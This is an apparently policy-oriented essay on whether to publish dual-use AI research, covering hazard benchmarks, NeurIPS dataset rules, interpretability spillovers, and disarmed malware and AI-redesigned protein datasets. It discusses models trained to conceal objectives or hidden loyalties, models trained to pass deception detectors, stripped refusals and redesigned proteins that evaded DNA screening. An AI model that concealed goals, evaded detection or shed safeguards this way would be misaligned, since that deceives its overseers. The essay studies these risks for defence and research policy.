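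Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also excluded a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous. The remaining questions are about standard methods that scientists use for beneficial research, although some could also help someone misuse a virus.

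SecureBio tested virologists on questions in their own specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

| | WMDP | VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2024 | 2025 |
| Size | 4,157 questions by its authors' count | 322 questions |
| Measures | Knowledge of facts close to dangerous ones | Practical troubleshooting in virology |
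| Vetting | Checks by at least two experts, further sensitivity review, export-control review | Blind expert review, removal of questions that web searches can answer |
| Hazardous material | 122 biology questions withheld | A small part of virology excluded from the start |
| Access to the questions | Anyone | Restricted |

The different release terms make sense given how the teams chose their questions. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted material that would add little risk if published, and they judged that even a low-skilled person could find much of what they covered through routine online sources. SecureBio chose questions that people couldn't answer that way. This makes the VCT a better test of expertise, but it also makes the answers more useful to someone who wants to misuse them, because they are hard to find elsewhere.

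Newer tests have mostly supplemented these two rather than replaced them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, describes a new unlearning method but still uses WMDP to measure success. One of the models it tests is Zephyr-7B, which Li, Pan and colleagues also used. Reflection AI used the VCT, now with 279 questions, alongside a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. None of these scores directly shows whether a model helps people do more in a real laboratory.

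### The case for open tests

Li, Pan and colleagues published WMDP partly because they thought private tests were holding back research. AI companies tested their models for dangerous abilities, but outsiders often couldn't see the details. The tests also covered only a few specific scenarios, so a low score did not show that a model was safe in general.

Later work on WMDP supports their argument that open tests are easier to check. Because the questions were public, O'Brien and colleagues could find and remove those that revealed their own answers. If WMDP had been private, its owners might have found the same flaw, but everyone else would have had to trust them to look for it.

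The VCT shows why this matters. Models outperform expert virologists, who averaged a surprisingly low 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. SecureBio's explanation is that each reference answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, which one virologist working alone often misses, while models have learned the views of the whole field. Some reference answers may also be wrong or too specific, and SecureBio noticed a few cases where AI systems consistently disagreed with the answer key. Blind review makes widespread errors less likely, but a reader without access to the questions can't tell how much of the gap such errors explain.

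Defenders also need tests to measure whether a method for removing dangerous knowledge works. Li, Pan and colleagues saw the lack of a public benchmark as a bottleneck, and the continued use of their benchmark, WMDP, suggests that researchers did need one.

These arguments count strongly against keeping a test completely private, but less so against gated access. An independent virologist could check the VCT's answer key under a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can request the WMDP biology papers through a form. But gating excludes people who have no recognised institution or don't know whom to ask, and it makes criticism depend partly on the goodwill of the test's owners.

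The added risk of publishing the answers also changes over time. Hiding a reference answer achieves little once a widely available model can and will answer the question correctly. But this applies only to questions that models answer well, and a misuser without the answer key may not know which those are.

### What NeurIPS requires in 2026

The 2026 NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets track strongly favours open release. Authors must give reviewers access to their data at submission, and can use a private link to do so. The data must be public by the deadline for the final version, or NeurIPS (2026) may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings. Authors can keep part of a test private, for example to keep its questions out of models' training data, but the public part must be the main contribution. Synthetic datasets follow the same hosting rules as any others.

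NeurIPS allows gated access as an "exceptional measure", and its hosting guidelines list support for it among the features authors can compare when choosing a platform. The restriction must be necessary for the public good. The procedure for getting access must already exist, be open to a large section of the public, work quickly and be sure to last for many years. NeurIPS gives PhysioNet, a medical data repository, as a good example. Users there learn how to handle data about people and agree to the rules.

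Authors must also describe the dataset in a file that programs can read, in a format called Croissant. Since 2026, the file has had to include "responsible AI" metadata on:

- the dataset's limitations and biases;
- any personal or sensitive information;
- the uses for which there is evidence that the data are valid;
- its likely social impact, including the risk of misuse and any mitigations;
- whether it contains synthetic data;
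- which datasets it came from and how the authors produced it.

The NeurIPS 2026 Evaluations and Datasets Track may reject submissions that lack responsible AI metadata. Its chairs introduced the requirement partly to reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. The chairs expect the metadata to help by telling researchers when and how to use the data. Like any warning, this guidance mainly prevents honest mistakes, but the metadata also gives other people a written risk assessment to examine.

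The metadata are more useful for some of the risks from synthetic data. Authors have to identify the generator or the prompts they used, which could reveal that a modified model wrote the data. Readers worried about inherited traits would want to know this first.

### Where the NeurIPS rules conflict

If a team builds a test like the VCT and concludes that its answers could help someone misuse a virus, the team must describe this risk in the metadata. The safeguards question in the checklist also encourages the team to control access. But the team must make the dataset public within months unless the exception applies.

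It might not qualify. Preventing biological attacks is surely a public good, but NeurIPS's own example is ethically sensitive medical data, which is also better suited to a gate that is open to a large section of the public. Most people who want hospital records for research are honest, and a course on privacy makes them more careful. But a malicious person with the right training could take the same course. Keeping them out would require examining people's purposes and affiliations, which would probably make the gate slower and open to fewer people than NeurIPS wants.

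The team could follow WMDP and publish milder questions while withholding the most dangerous ones. This fits the rule on private test sets and is probably the best option when the milder questions are a good substitute. When they aren't, the team has to publish a weaker test, release something it considers dangerous or submit the paper elsewhere.

The penalties also favour release. NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if it thinks the authors have misused gated access, but it does not generally reject a paper because its authors answered N/A to the safeguards question. An author who isn't sure how dangerous a dataset is therefore puts the paper at more risk by restricting access than by dismissing the danger. NeurIPS reasonably wants to stop authors from hiding data behind legal agreements for their own convenience. Most datasets in the track are probably harmless, but the rule is a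 poor fit for the few that aren't.

A smaller problem arises from the metadata. For a synthetic dataset of harmful chatbot answers, the prompts that got past the chatbot's refusals may be more dangerous than the answers, yet NeurIPS asks authors to document the prompts or seeds they used. Authors could instead describe the method in general terms and explain what they left out.

The other problem is that the metadata rules apply only to new datasets. If a team submits an executable environment with no new data, NeurIPS does not require the team to follow the dataset hosting rules, so it need not fill in the field on misuse. The team must still release the code when it submits the paper and answer the ordinary checklist. An environment for practising network break-ins could therefore come with less documentation of its risks than a harmless dataset.

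### Tests that produce illegal images

To find out whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse imagery, a tester may have to make it produce some. In the United Kingdom, making or possessing such an image is a crime even if a computer generated it, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Computer-generated images often include the likeness of real children, and offenders also use them to groom and blackmail children.

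There was no general protection for testing either. In November 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for these risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Companies that tested their own models could be prosecuted for what the tests produced.

Parliament responded with a special exemption in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create legal defences for people whom the government has authorised to test technology. These testers could investigate whether someone has built or adapted a system to produce the prohibited material, and whether an ordinary system could produce it. The power also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government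 can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it and withdraw it.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act became law, but it does not protect any tester by itself. Before a company or charity can rely on the new defence, the Secretary of State must make regulations and the government must then authorise it as a tester. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations in draft, under the procedure set out in the *Supplementary delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted to produce child sexual abuse imagery, but the official text lists that offence as not yet in force.

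A researcher might answer N/A because the images were synthetic and the work was only an evaluation. Both reasons would be true, but the project could still be a serious crime. Even with authorisation, the results would not necessarily be safe to release. The Act allows defences for activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing, but these would probably not cover publishing the images as a dataset. An authorised team could still publish how often each model produced prohibited material, without releasing any of it.

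## Does research into how models work help people misuse them?

Interpretability researchers mostly publish explanations, which people can't run or train models on as they can with a benchmark. An explanation can still contribute to harm if engineers use it to build more capable models, which are also more useful to people who misuse them, or if someone uses it to weaken the protections of a model they already have. Researchers may also release something harmful with the explanation, such as a model organism. The best-documented case involves more capable models, though its link to misuse is weak.

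### From induction heads to a new architecture

Most language models are transformers. Their main component, attention, compares every token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models need less computation because they process a text in order and keep a running summary of it. But in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language.

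In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used interpretability research to look for the reason. Earlier that year, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Quill" once, an induction head helps the model write "Quill" the next time it reaches "Inspector". Olsson and colleagues argued that this ability explains most of a transformer's in-context learning, its capacity to pick up a pattern from the text it is given.

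Fu and colleagues used two small tests of this ability. In the induction test, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as a 2, c 4, b 3 and d 1, and must answer 2 when it sees a again. They compared two older state space models against attention and their new layer, H3.

| Model | Induction (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
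|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D (older) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

From the failures of the older models, Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't reliably remember a token that came after a particular event, or compare tokens across a text. They designed H3 to do both. Its output, in simplified form, is

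$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three versions of the input that the layer learns to compute, $\odot$ is multiplication position by position, and each SSM is a small state space model. To remember that a goes with 3, the layer can work as follows:

1. The shift model carries each token forward, so the layer still has a when it reaches 3.
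2. The inner multiplication lets the 3 through because the token before it was a.
3. The diagonal model stores the 3 for the rest of the text.
4. The outer multiplication releases the 3 when a appears again.

Researchers turned a finding about how transformers work into a test that exposed a weakness in a rival architecture and then guided the repair.

### How much the finding contributed

Fu and colleagues also trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The transformer scored 20.6.

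| Main layer | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 beat the older layer by 3.0 points and nearly matched the transformer. But the models that beat the transformer kept two attention layers, and in those models H3 was only 0.2 points better than the older layer, so most of their success came from combining attention with another kind of layer. Research on induction heads can't explain all of the 3.0-point gain either, because Fu and colleagues also borrowed from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention needs.

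A few months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. It used recall and induction tests to identify which properties of attention to copy in a layer that needs less compute, such as letting any two points in a text affect each other at any distance. At 335 million parameters, the Hyena model matched a transformer while using 20% less training compute. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the H3 and Hyena papers, quotes the Hyena paper's acknowledgement that the work "would not have been possible" without, among other things, research on the mechanisms of transformers.

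Papers tend to be generous in acknowledging earlier work, and the tests themselves were not new. *Zoology* (2023) traces work on associative recall in neural networks back to 1969 and lists several teams that tested architectures on it from 2014 onwards. Fu and colleagues could therefore have used such a test without knowing about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think that recall mattered for language. Architecture designers borrowed this idea from interpretability research, but according to *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), researchers comparing architectures on these tasks had not yet used the field's causal interventions, which involve changing a model's internals to see what each part does.

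The idea may have had a lasting effect. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a later state space model that uses the content of a text to decide what to keep in its summary. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) also cites better state space models as evidence that interpretability leads to improvements. The researcher Lawrence Chan, commenting on the case study, wrote that as far as he knew, no real capability advance from interpretability had persisted as models grew. His claim is harder to defend now that companies have released models with Mamba layers, such as IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, although these models also use some attention.

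H3 is still weak evidence about misuse. A more efficient architecture helps a fraudster about as much as it helps anyone else who uses language models, and few fraudsters train their own. Most people who worry about capability spillovers fear instead that AI systems will become very powerful before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making them do what their developers intend.

### Weakening a model's protections

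After researchers published a study of refusal in open-weight models, other people released copies of such models with the refusals removed. These copies are more direct evidence that the research helps people misuse models than any evidence about capability, because a misuser can download them.

The number of copies is weaker evidence about the amount of harm. Fine-tuning could already undo refusals, so some of these copies would probably have appeared anyway. The number also doesn't show how people use them, since a novelist or a security tester may dislike refusals as much as a criminal does. The study probably made refusals easier to remove, but measuring how much risk it added would require comparing its method with older ones and finding evidence of how people use the resulting models.

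Defenders also learned from the same episode that refusals are easy to remove. A company that thinks its model's refusals are robust may release a model it would otherwise have kept on its own servers. Knowing that they aren't gives the company a reason to try other protections, such as filtering training data, which O'Brien and colleagues tested.

Publishing a way to detect bad behaviour can also help people evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of Grover, a model that researchers built in 2019 to generate fake news for study. When the team used Grover's detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, worry that AI companies could similarly train models against published tools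 for detecting deception. The models might then pass those tests while remaining deceptive in ways nobody had thought to test.

### Releasing a model with a deliberate flaw

Model organisms are working artefacts, so people can use them without first building something from an explanation. Researchers have made quite different choices about releasing them.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small open models on bad advice to produce emergent misalignment, and published the models, data and code. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of Anthropic's Claude to conceal an objective. The researchers kept the model private and asked four teams to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave 56 models hidden flaws, such as secret geopolitical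 loyalties, and published the models for others to practise on.

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights anyway, so readers can't tell from the model's private release how dangerous Marks and colleagues thought the flaw was. Their experiment is also some evidence for openness. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Outside auditors may therefore need more than chat access to learn how to find such flaws.

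In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn compares approaches to AI safety with approaches to pandemics. He objects to research that makes a virus more dangerous in order to study defences, because the researchers are certain to end up with a dangerous virus but may not get a vaccine. Someone could make the same objection to building any model organism, such as a model trained to deceive.

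The comparison exaggerates the danger of the model organisms in these papers. They don't spread by themselves, and a model trained on bad advice is no more capable than the model it came from. Anyone who could run one of the small models could probably make a similar one cheaply, so publishing the weights saves little work for someone who wants to misuse them. The risk would be greater if the original model was expensive to train, or if the flaw was something a criminal would want.

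Models with hidden flaws are a harder case, because someone could rename a published one and pass it off as ordinary. The 56 models in *AuditBench* could also give a saboteur working examples of concealment, though they give auditors the same examples. This argument is based on possible rather than observed misuse. The three papers don't settle whether such misuse happens, since researchers who write a paper before releasing a model can't report what others later do with it.

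### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more systematic way to weigh such cases. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay often borrowed an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders because they can fix it quickly and send the fix to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this holds for AI. For example, when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't fix.

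Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it. The next table applies the framework to the discovery of induction heads, with "attackers" meaning people who would misuse a language model.

| Factor | Question | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers** | | |
| Independent discovery | Could attackers find this out themselves? | Most couldn't, but the teams able to build new architectures might have |
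| Sharing | Would it spread among attackers anyway? | Probably not, as it has no obvious criminal use |
| Receptiveness | Will attackers read and understand it? | Few will, since it is written for specialists |
| Sufficiency | Does it contain all they need? | No, as Fu and colleagues still had to design and train a new model |
| Transferability | Can knowledge with one purpose serve another? | Yes, an explanation of transformers helped to improve their rivals |
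| **Defenders** | | |
| Independent discovery | Would defenders have had the insight or known of the problem anyway? | They might have found it later, but it didn't reveal an attack |
| Ability to use it | Can defenders understand and apply it? | Interpretability researchers can |
| Resources | How many more people will look for a solution? | Many researchers built on it, though not to stop a particular misuse |
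| Available solutions | Can any defence work? | There is no particular attack to defend against |
| Cost of spreading a solution | Can one organisation impose it, or must many people act? | This doesn't arise without a solution |

The result is close to zero on both sides. Transferability is the only factor that clearly suggests a risk, and the transfer was to general capability. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their framework to direct, intentional harm and leave out economic and scientific benefits, so it can't show whether a general improvement in AI is good overall.

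The assessment of the refusal study would be different, mainly on sufficiency. A reader of the study needed some skill to use it, but a person who downloads a finished copy needs very little. Shevlane and Dafoe say the people who gain most from a publication are in the "Goldilocks zone", meaning they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. An original insight mostly helps people who are nearly experts, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who can't afford the training.

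How hard it is to distribute a fix also depends on how people get the model, since a company can add a new protection to a model it hosts but not to copies people have already downloaded.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They would have researchers ignore the common marginal risk argument that a paper is harmless because another group will soon publish the same result, or because it adds little to the existing literature. If ten teams are close to the same dangerous result, each can truthfully say that withholding its own paper would change nothing, so all ten publish. Their advice seems right for results that nobody has published yet. It is less convincing for results already in the literature, because the earlier papers remain available even if the whole field withholds new ones.

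They also recommend judging a line of research instead of a single paper. Some people dismissed the risk of GPT-2 because its output was hard to direct, but within a year other researchers had built models that were easier to direct. For interpretability, this means asking what a finding could lead to after several more papers. That is much harder to answer than whether anyone can misuse the finding today.

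### Should interpretability researchers publish everything?

Hobbhahn and Chan think that there is no general answer. They want researchers to consider how much each finding could advance alignment compared with capability, and to choose an audience accordingly:

1. A private document for a small circle of trusted people.
2. A post on a forum where many readers care about alignment.
3. A public preprint.
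4. A paper at a major conference.

They think a fundamental insight into how neural networks learn is riskier than a method for detecting a particular property, and see very little risk in one more example of a known mechanism. They advise caution because a publication can't be taken back. They also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, so safely publishing five minor results tells a researcher little about whether a major one would be safe to publish.

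The advice is sensible, but researchers may not be able to make the prediction it depends on. Olsson and colleagues were describing transformers, and they would have needed considerable foresight to expect their work to help a competing architecture. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest asking a more senior colleague, which helps if that colleague is better at predicting such effects.

Hobbhahn's earlier case for publishing is that interpretability favours defenders. If a new tool reveals that a model is dangerous, its developer can turn it off at once, whereas someone who wants a better model still has to invent the improvement. He also thinks alignment probably requires a detailed understanding of models, while engineers can improve capability by trial and error. Interpretability tools have other advantages, such as working on small models and during training, before deployment. He makes exceptions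 for some findings, especially those that show how to improve a model without explaining why the improvement works.

This is a good argument about capability but a weaker one about misuse, because a person with a copy of a model's weights may be able to act on an explanation as quickly as the developer can. If researchers find the component that makes a model cautious, the developer can use that finding to strengthen it, but a misuser with the weights can use it to weaken the same component. Who benefits more depends on who has the weights, which Hobbhahn's comparison leaves out.

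In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares supports interpretability research but expects it to become riskier as it improves. He guesses that the field isn't close to insights that would greatly improve capability, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expects that researchers who learn enough to make AI much safer will find serious capability improvements along the way, so they would have to start working in private before reaching their goal. Ideally, they would do so in a network of organisations that share findings and promise not to use them to advance capability. He thinks privacy matters much more for research aimed directly at capability.

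The mechanism Soares proposes is plausible. He predicts major spillovers only after the field succeeds, so their absence so far is weak evidence against him, but this also makes his warning hard to test in time. A commenter on his post raised a drawback of secrecy, arguing that interpretability will improve more through thousands of people using, criticising and fixing shared software than through one great insight. If so, a closed network might avoid dangerous discoveries mainly because it would make few discoveries at all.

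Others doubt that interpretability affects capability enough to justify much caution. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, pointed out that making a model easier to interpret often makes it worse at its task. He also thought that much of this research might not matter to engineers working on either safety or capability. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, took direct effects such as the influence of induction heads seriously, but thought that tracking indirect ones was too hard and too paralysing. He also thought that research likely to do direct harm was usually not worth doing, so there would be no need to decide whether to publish it.

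Orgad and colleagues cite some empirical support for these doubts. A 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations of interpretability papers did not credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. In a benchmark that Orgad and colleagues also cite, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Someone who wants to misuse a model and cares only about results would probably choose these simpler methods too.

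But the same evidence weakens the case for the research. If interpretability has little effect on capability because it doesn't yet work very well, it probably has little effect on safety for the same reason. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the two effects will grow together. The sceptics' argument therefore supports publishing most current work openly, but not a permanent exemption for the field.

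### Does the aim of understanding settle the question?

Researchers who answer N/A because their paper only explains a model are relying on the paper's aim. Orgad and colleagues also use aims to define the field, but not to judge its results. They call work interpretability-oriented if it aims to explain or analyse a model, and actionable if its insights inform actions towards some other objective, such as safety or better performance. They know that some researchers regard performance gains from interpretability as a dual-use problem, but they still want the field to pursue both safety and performance.

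By these definitions, a paper can aim purely at understanding and still change what other people do. Research on induction heads is an example, and Orgad and colleagues present its influence on Mamba as a success. So a project's aim isn't enough to determine whether its results are risky, even if the researchers describe that aim honestly.

Orgad and colleagues suggest two more informative measures. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies an action, and validation is how well it shows that the action works. They want researchers to do better on both by proposing specific interventions, testing them on realistic models and checking that they beat simpler methods. A paper that does this is more useful to developers. It may also be more useful to people who want to misuse a model, if the intervention affects the model's protections.

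A low score doesn't prove that a paper is safe. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, on how transformers store information, as an example of work that recommended no specific action. Later researchers used its insight to develop methods for editing what a model knows, and they provided precise instructions and evidence that the methods worked. If Geva and colleagues had judged the risk in 2021 by what a reader could do with their paper then, they would have missed most of its later uses, good or bad.

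## How far from the real thing must data be?

Researchers who call their data far from anything real could mean at least four things: that they didn't derive the data from real items, that the data don't look real, that the items wouldn't work if someone used them, or that practising on the items wouldn't help anyone with a real task. Each is a separate test and relates to a different kind of harm.

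| Test | Question | Harm it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Does it derive from real items? | Exposing people in the source data, or passing on a teacher model's traits |
| Resemblance | Does it look like real items? | Deceiving people |
| Function | Would it work if someone used it? | Direct use as a tool or weapon |
| Transfer | Does skill gained on it carry over to real tasks? | Practice, by a person or a model |

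A dataset passes a test if it is far from the real thing in the respect being tested. Passing one test doesn't imply passing another, as with keys and locks. A key cut from the manufacturer's code passes the test of origin, because the locksmith never needs to see the original, but it still opens the door. A bent wire passes the test of resemblance and may open the door too. A chocolate key cast from the real one fails the tests of origin and resemblance, but it can't open anything. Picking a practice lock harms nobody because the lock guards nothing, but the skill also works on front doors. A thief can open a front door with a stolen key without learning anything about locks.

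Authors who answer N/A because their data are synthetic are reporting only on origin.

### Poisons from a drug-discovery model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to look for new drugs. Its researchers had never thought about misuse until the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited them to give a talk on it. They worked mostly on computers and had assumed that worries about dangerous chemicals didn't apply to them, so they would probably have answered "not applicable" on a misuse checklist.

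The company's molecule generator normally avoids candidates that a second model predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers had it search for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins later described how the article came to be published.

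The 40,000 molecules included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, which the team recognised by checking public databases. Many others were new and had higher predicted toxicity than the known agents. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers had asked for substances similar to VX but had not given the software VX's exact structure.

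The VX on the list passes the test of origin in a narrow sense, because nobody copied it, but fails in a broader sense, because the generator had learned from real molecules. An artificial item that happens to match a real one, as this VX does, is just as dangerous, however it came about.

The new molecules are harder to judge. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, points out that nobody made or tested any of them. It interprets the experiment as showing how easily someone can redirect a drug-discovery system towards poisons, but not that these molecules are poisonous. A toxicity model can be wrong, and it is probably least reliable for molecules unlike those it was trained on.

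But a long list can contain many working poisons even if the success rate is low. If one in a thousand of 40,000 proposed molecules worked as predicted, the list would contain 40 working poisons. A reader would have to make and test the molecules to find out which ones work, which is a considerable obstacle for most people.

The known agents would certainly work, but their structures were already public, so any marginal risk comes from the new molecules, which nobody has tested. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the article, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". That argument is good for the known agents but weaker for the new molecules, because nobody knows what they would do.

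Urbina and colleagues released much less than they had. They left details of the method out of the article but let the reviewers see them. The chart on the article's first page plots the predicted toxicity of the generated molecules and shows the structure of only one, VX. Spiez approved the manuscript before the team submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then cut more details. The article took five months to appear. Withholding the method offers only limited protection, because the generator resembles open-source software that anyone can get. Ekins has since asked whether the work should have happened at all, and recommends weighing the benefits and risks of such a project before it starts.

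### Proteins rewritten by AI

The molecule generator started from a goal and sometimes produced a known weapon. Protein-design software can also start from a known protein and rewrite it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Quite different chains can fold into similar shapes, so a rewritten protein may have an unfamiliar chain and still have the same function.

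This matters to companies that make DNA to order, because they use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and found that the screening software did not reliably recognise the new versions. They then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to keep working. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* gives the toxin ricin as an example of a redesigned protein.

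These proteins fail the test of origin, since each derives from a real protein of concern. They can pass a test of resemblance that compares chains but fail one that compares predicted shapes. Wittmann and colleagues worked only on computers, so they didn't find out how many of the redesigned proteins would function.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones and tested the new versions in the laboratory. A redesigned protein did not necessarily keep the original's activity, even when its predicted shape was nearly the same. They concluded that AI systems could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both kept working and escaped the checks. Finding out what each version did also took a lot of time, skill and money.

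That is the best evidence on the function of such proteins, and it is reassuring, but a revised abstract of *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* limits the conclusion to common models in use in early 2024, when the study began. Protein design has improved since. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that models have already produced working proteins that don't exist in nature. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* reports that laboratories have confirmed a growing number of designs, but it describes the step from a computed design to a working molecule as unreliable.

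The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that laboratory testing is still necessary to know whether a designed protein or molecule functions. A researcher with a file of untested designs therefore can't honestly say whether they work. There would be "no evidence that they function" even if half of them were deadly, because nobody has tested them.

### How the redesigned proteins came out

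The release was more elaborate than the release of the toxic molecules. The team started the project in late 2023 and kept it confidential while working on patches with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. It published only after the patches were in wide use. This follows the practice of responsible disclosure in computer security.

The team also had to decide what to do with its data and code. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. Microsoft describes the compromise, which is a form of gated access run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit:

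1. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive data and the most critical software.
2. A researcher who wants access gives a name, an affiliation and an intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
4. An approved researcher signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.
5. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

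Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for all this permanently. Microsoft believes that *Science*, which published the article, is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access to dangerous information.

This seems better than leaving details out of an article, because a qualified sceptic can apply for access. But it requires an expert committee and a permanent budget, which few dataset creators could arrange. Although all the material was computer-generated, the team sorted it by how hazardous it was and did not treat its origin as a reason to release it.

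### Why a similarity score can mislead

Resemblance is the easiest kind of distance to put a number on, so it is tempting to let that number stand for the others. The simplest score for two chains of equal length is the share of positions at which they match:

$$\text{identity} = \frac{\text{number of matching positions}}{\text{length of the chain}}.$$

The same score works on sentences. Suppose a cupboard holds a poisonous blue pill and a harmless red one, and the dangerous original sentence is "Take the blue pill".

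| Sentence | Matching words | Identity with the original | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow the azure tablet | 1 of 4 | 25% | Yes |
| Take the red pill | 3 of 4 | 75% | No |

A rule that clears any sentence with an identity below 50% would release the harmful sentence and block the harmless one. A different cut-off could block both or release both, but none would block only the harmful sentence, because it is the less similar of the two.

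A score based on meaning would sort the sentences correctly. The equivalent for proteins is a score based on what the protein does. Wittmann and colleagues' improved detection suggests that software can get closer to that, though a score computed from a predicted shape is still a prediction. Distance to the closest record has a related weakness as a measure of privacy, since a synthetic patient can be far from every real one and still reveal private information about a real person.

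Similarity scores are useful for finding near-copies. They are much less useful for showing that whatever is left is safe.

### Malware that cannot run

Some working rules are based on what the data can do rather than how closely it resembles the real thing. SOREL-20M, a dataset for training models to detect malware, describes nearly 20 million Windows files and includes about 10 million downloadable malware samples. Harang and Rudd (2020) say they "disarmed" each sample by changing two values in its header, the part of a file that tells Windows how to run it.

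The samples are real malware, so they completely fail the tests of origin and resemblance. They have to be real because a detector trained on imitations might miss real malware. In a listing of the dataset, Sophos AI, the research group that published it, calls the files "disarmed but otherwise complete". The criterion is that a file must not run as downloaded.

Sophos AI applied this criterion to its own release and didn't have to satisfy an outside reviewer. Its *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) describes the dataset as the first of its size open to the general public, intended to improve malware detection across the industry. Sophos AI couldn't really withdraw the exemption. If someone restored a sample, that copy would be ordinary malware again, but the company would have no way of knowing and couldn't take back the other copies.

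Someone with the right skills can make a disarmed malware sample work again. The test of function should therefore include how much work it would take to restore an item, and whether the people who might misuse it could do that work. For SOREL-20M the added risk is probably small, because anyone able to restore old malware could probably get working malware elsewhere. This reasoning would not hold if the samples were secret or unusually powerful.

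This dataset is meant to teach skills that transfer to live malware, since a detector trained on its disarmed samples would otherwise be useless. Disarming the files doesn't stop a student from studying them to learn how malware works. When skills learned from a dataset do transfer, its creators still have to ask which skills those are and who wants them.

### Weakened germs

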